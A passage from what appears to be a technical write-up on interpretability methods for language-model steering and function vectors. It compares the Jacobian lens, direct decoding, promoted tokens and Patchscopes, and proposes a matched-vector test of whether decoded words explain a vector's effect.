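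A version of the lens that holds attention patterns fixed while computing the Jacobian found intermediate words about as well as the standard lens, and erasing its directions sometimes changed the output more. This fits the refusal experiment, where attention patterns mattered little. But changes in attention depend strongly on the prompt, so averaging over prompts would tend to remove them whether or not they matter in individual cases.

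### Running more of the model before decoding

Instead of approximating the later layers, a researcher can run them. This means running the model with and without v up to some later layer m and decoding the difference between the hidden states:

W_U · ( h_m with v − h_m without v )

If m is the layer where v enters, this is direct decoding. If m is the last layer, it gives the change in the logits, apart from normalisation, and its highest entries are close to the promoted tokens. Decoding at a later layer makes the words predict the output more accurately but explain it less well, because at the last layer they only describe the change in the output.

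Researchers can average the changes over many prompts to get one list for a vector, but this hides effects that depend on the query. Suppose a vector raises a capital's score by 5 on the prompt where it is the right answer and by 1 on 99 others. The average rise is 1.04, which is less than the 1.3 that "London" gained on the South Africa prompt alone. The averaged list might then feature famous capitals, much like the list from direct decoding. It is better to keep a separate list for each prompt and look for what the lists have in common.

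Training can also bring the later layers' response into the vector itself. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, adjusted function vectors to make the right answers more probable. Leaving out normalisation and a penalty on length, each training step moves the vector along

Jᵀ W_Uᵀ (y − p)

where p holds the model's probabilities and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other token. The step therefore adds the direction through which later layers raise the right answer on that prompt. Over many word pairs, the parts specific to single answers may average out and leave what the pairs share. This could be why words for the relation became easier to decode after training, although the training only rewarded answers.

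Methods such as Patchscopes, which run a vector through a second prompt, can produce phrases and describe how concepts relate, whereas a lens gives only a list of single tokens. But a language model can write a fluent description of nearly anything, including noise, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that free-text descriptions may include confabulations, meaning statements with no basis in the vector.

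| Method | Later layers included | What it can wrongly suggest | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding | none | words that later layers suppress | everything later layers produce |
| Decoding after one attention head | one head | words the head writes for almost any input | feed-forward blocks and combined effects |
| Jacobian lens | all, as an average linear map | effects that don't occur on a given prompt | effects specific to a query, and concepts without a single token |
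| Promoted tokens | all | side effects that have nothing to do with the task | how the effect arises, and its form on other prompts |
| Patchscopes | part of a second run | fluent but baseless descriptions | effects that the second prompt doesn't bring out |

None of these studies compares all five methods on the same steering vectors. For intermediate words in a model's reasoning, the Jacobian lens has the best causal evidence, since erasing or swapping its directions changed the output most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on promoted tokens were no better than those based on decoded tokens at helping a judge recognise the steered text, even though promoted tokens ought to predict an intervention best on prompts like those used to measure them.

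A sensible description of a feature can also leave out side effects of steering with it. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that steering two small models with one feature could promote words associated with another feature whose description seemed unrelated.

### A direct test of the decoded words

The rebuilding experiment with function vectors left the length of the rebuilt vectors open, and the optimiser determined everything that the top tokens did not. A simpler construction avoids both problems. Take the unembedding rows of the vector's top k tokens, multiplied by the final gains, and let P be the projection onto the space they span. Then set

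v_match = P v + r

where r is a random vector at right angles to that space, as long as the part of v it replaces. The new vector gives each of the k tokens exactly the same score as v does, and it has the same length. Everything else about it is random. If r happens to push other words into the top k, the researcher draws another.

The test starts by setting aside queries whose answers never appeared in the prompts used to extract v. Some of these queries should also use a different format, since function vectors depend on format. Before any steering, the researcher decodes v and records predictions for each held-out query. The researcher can compute one prediction by adding the vector's decoded scores, scaled by the final normalisation, to the unsteered logits. Another can come from a person who sees only the decoded word list and the query. A second person, who sees only the query, provides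 the baseline.

The researcher then runs the model with several vectors of equal length, at a few strengths and layers:

| Added vector | What it shares with v | Expected effect if the decoded words explain v |
|---|---|---|
| v | everything | full |
| v_match, for 20 random draws | the scores of the top k tokens | nearly full |
| v − P v, rescaled | everything except those scores | little |
| Random vector | only its length | none |

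A useful summary is the share of the improvement that the matched vector keeps:

share kept = (accuracy with v_match − accuracy with no vector) / (accuracy with v − accuracy with no vector)

If accuracy is 5% without a vector, 60% with v and 10% with v_match, the share is 9%. With 200 held-out queries, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily detect the difference between 60% and 10%. The random vector matters because most of v_match may be noise, which could disrupt the model and hide a real effect of the words. Adding P v alone, at its natural length, also checks for this.

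The researcher should also check whether each answer rises more on its own query than on the others, because accuracy alone can't distinguish a general boost from an effect specific to each query.

The same construction works for any decoder that scores words linearly. Replacing the rows of W_U with those of W_U J_ℓ gives a vector matched on the Jacobian lens's top words. If that vector reproduced the effect and the vector matched on directly decoded words did not, the effect could be put into words, but only after accounting for what the later layers do.
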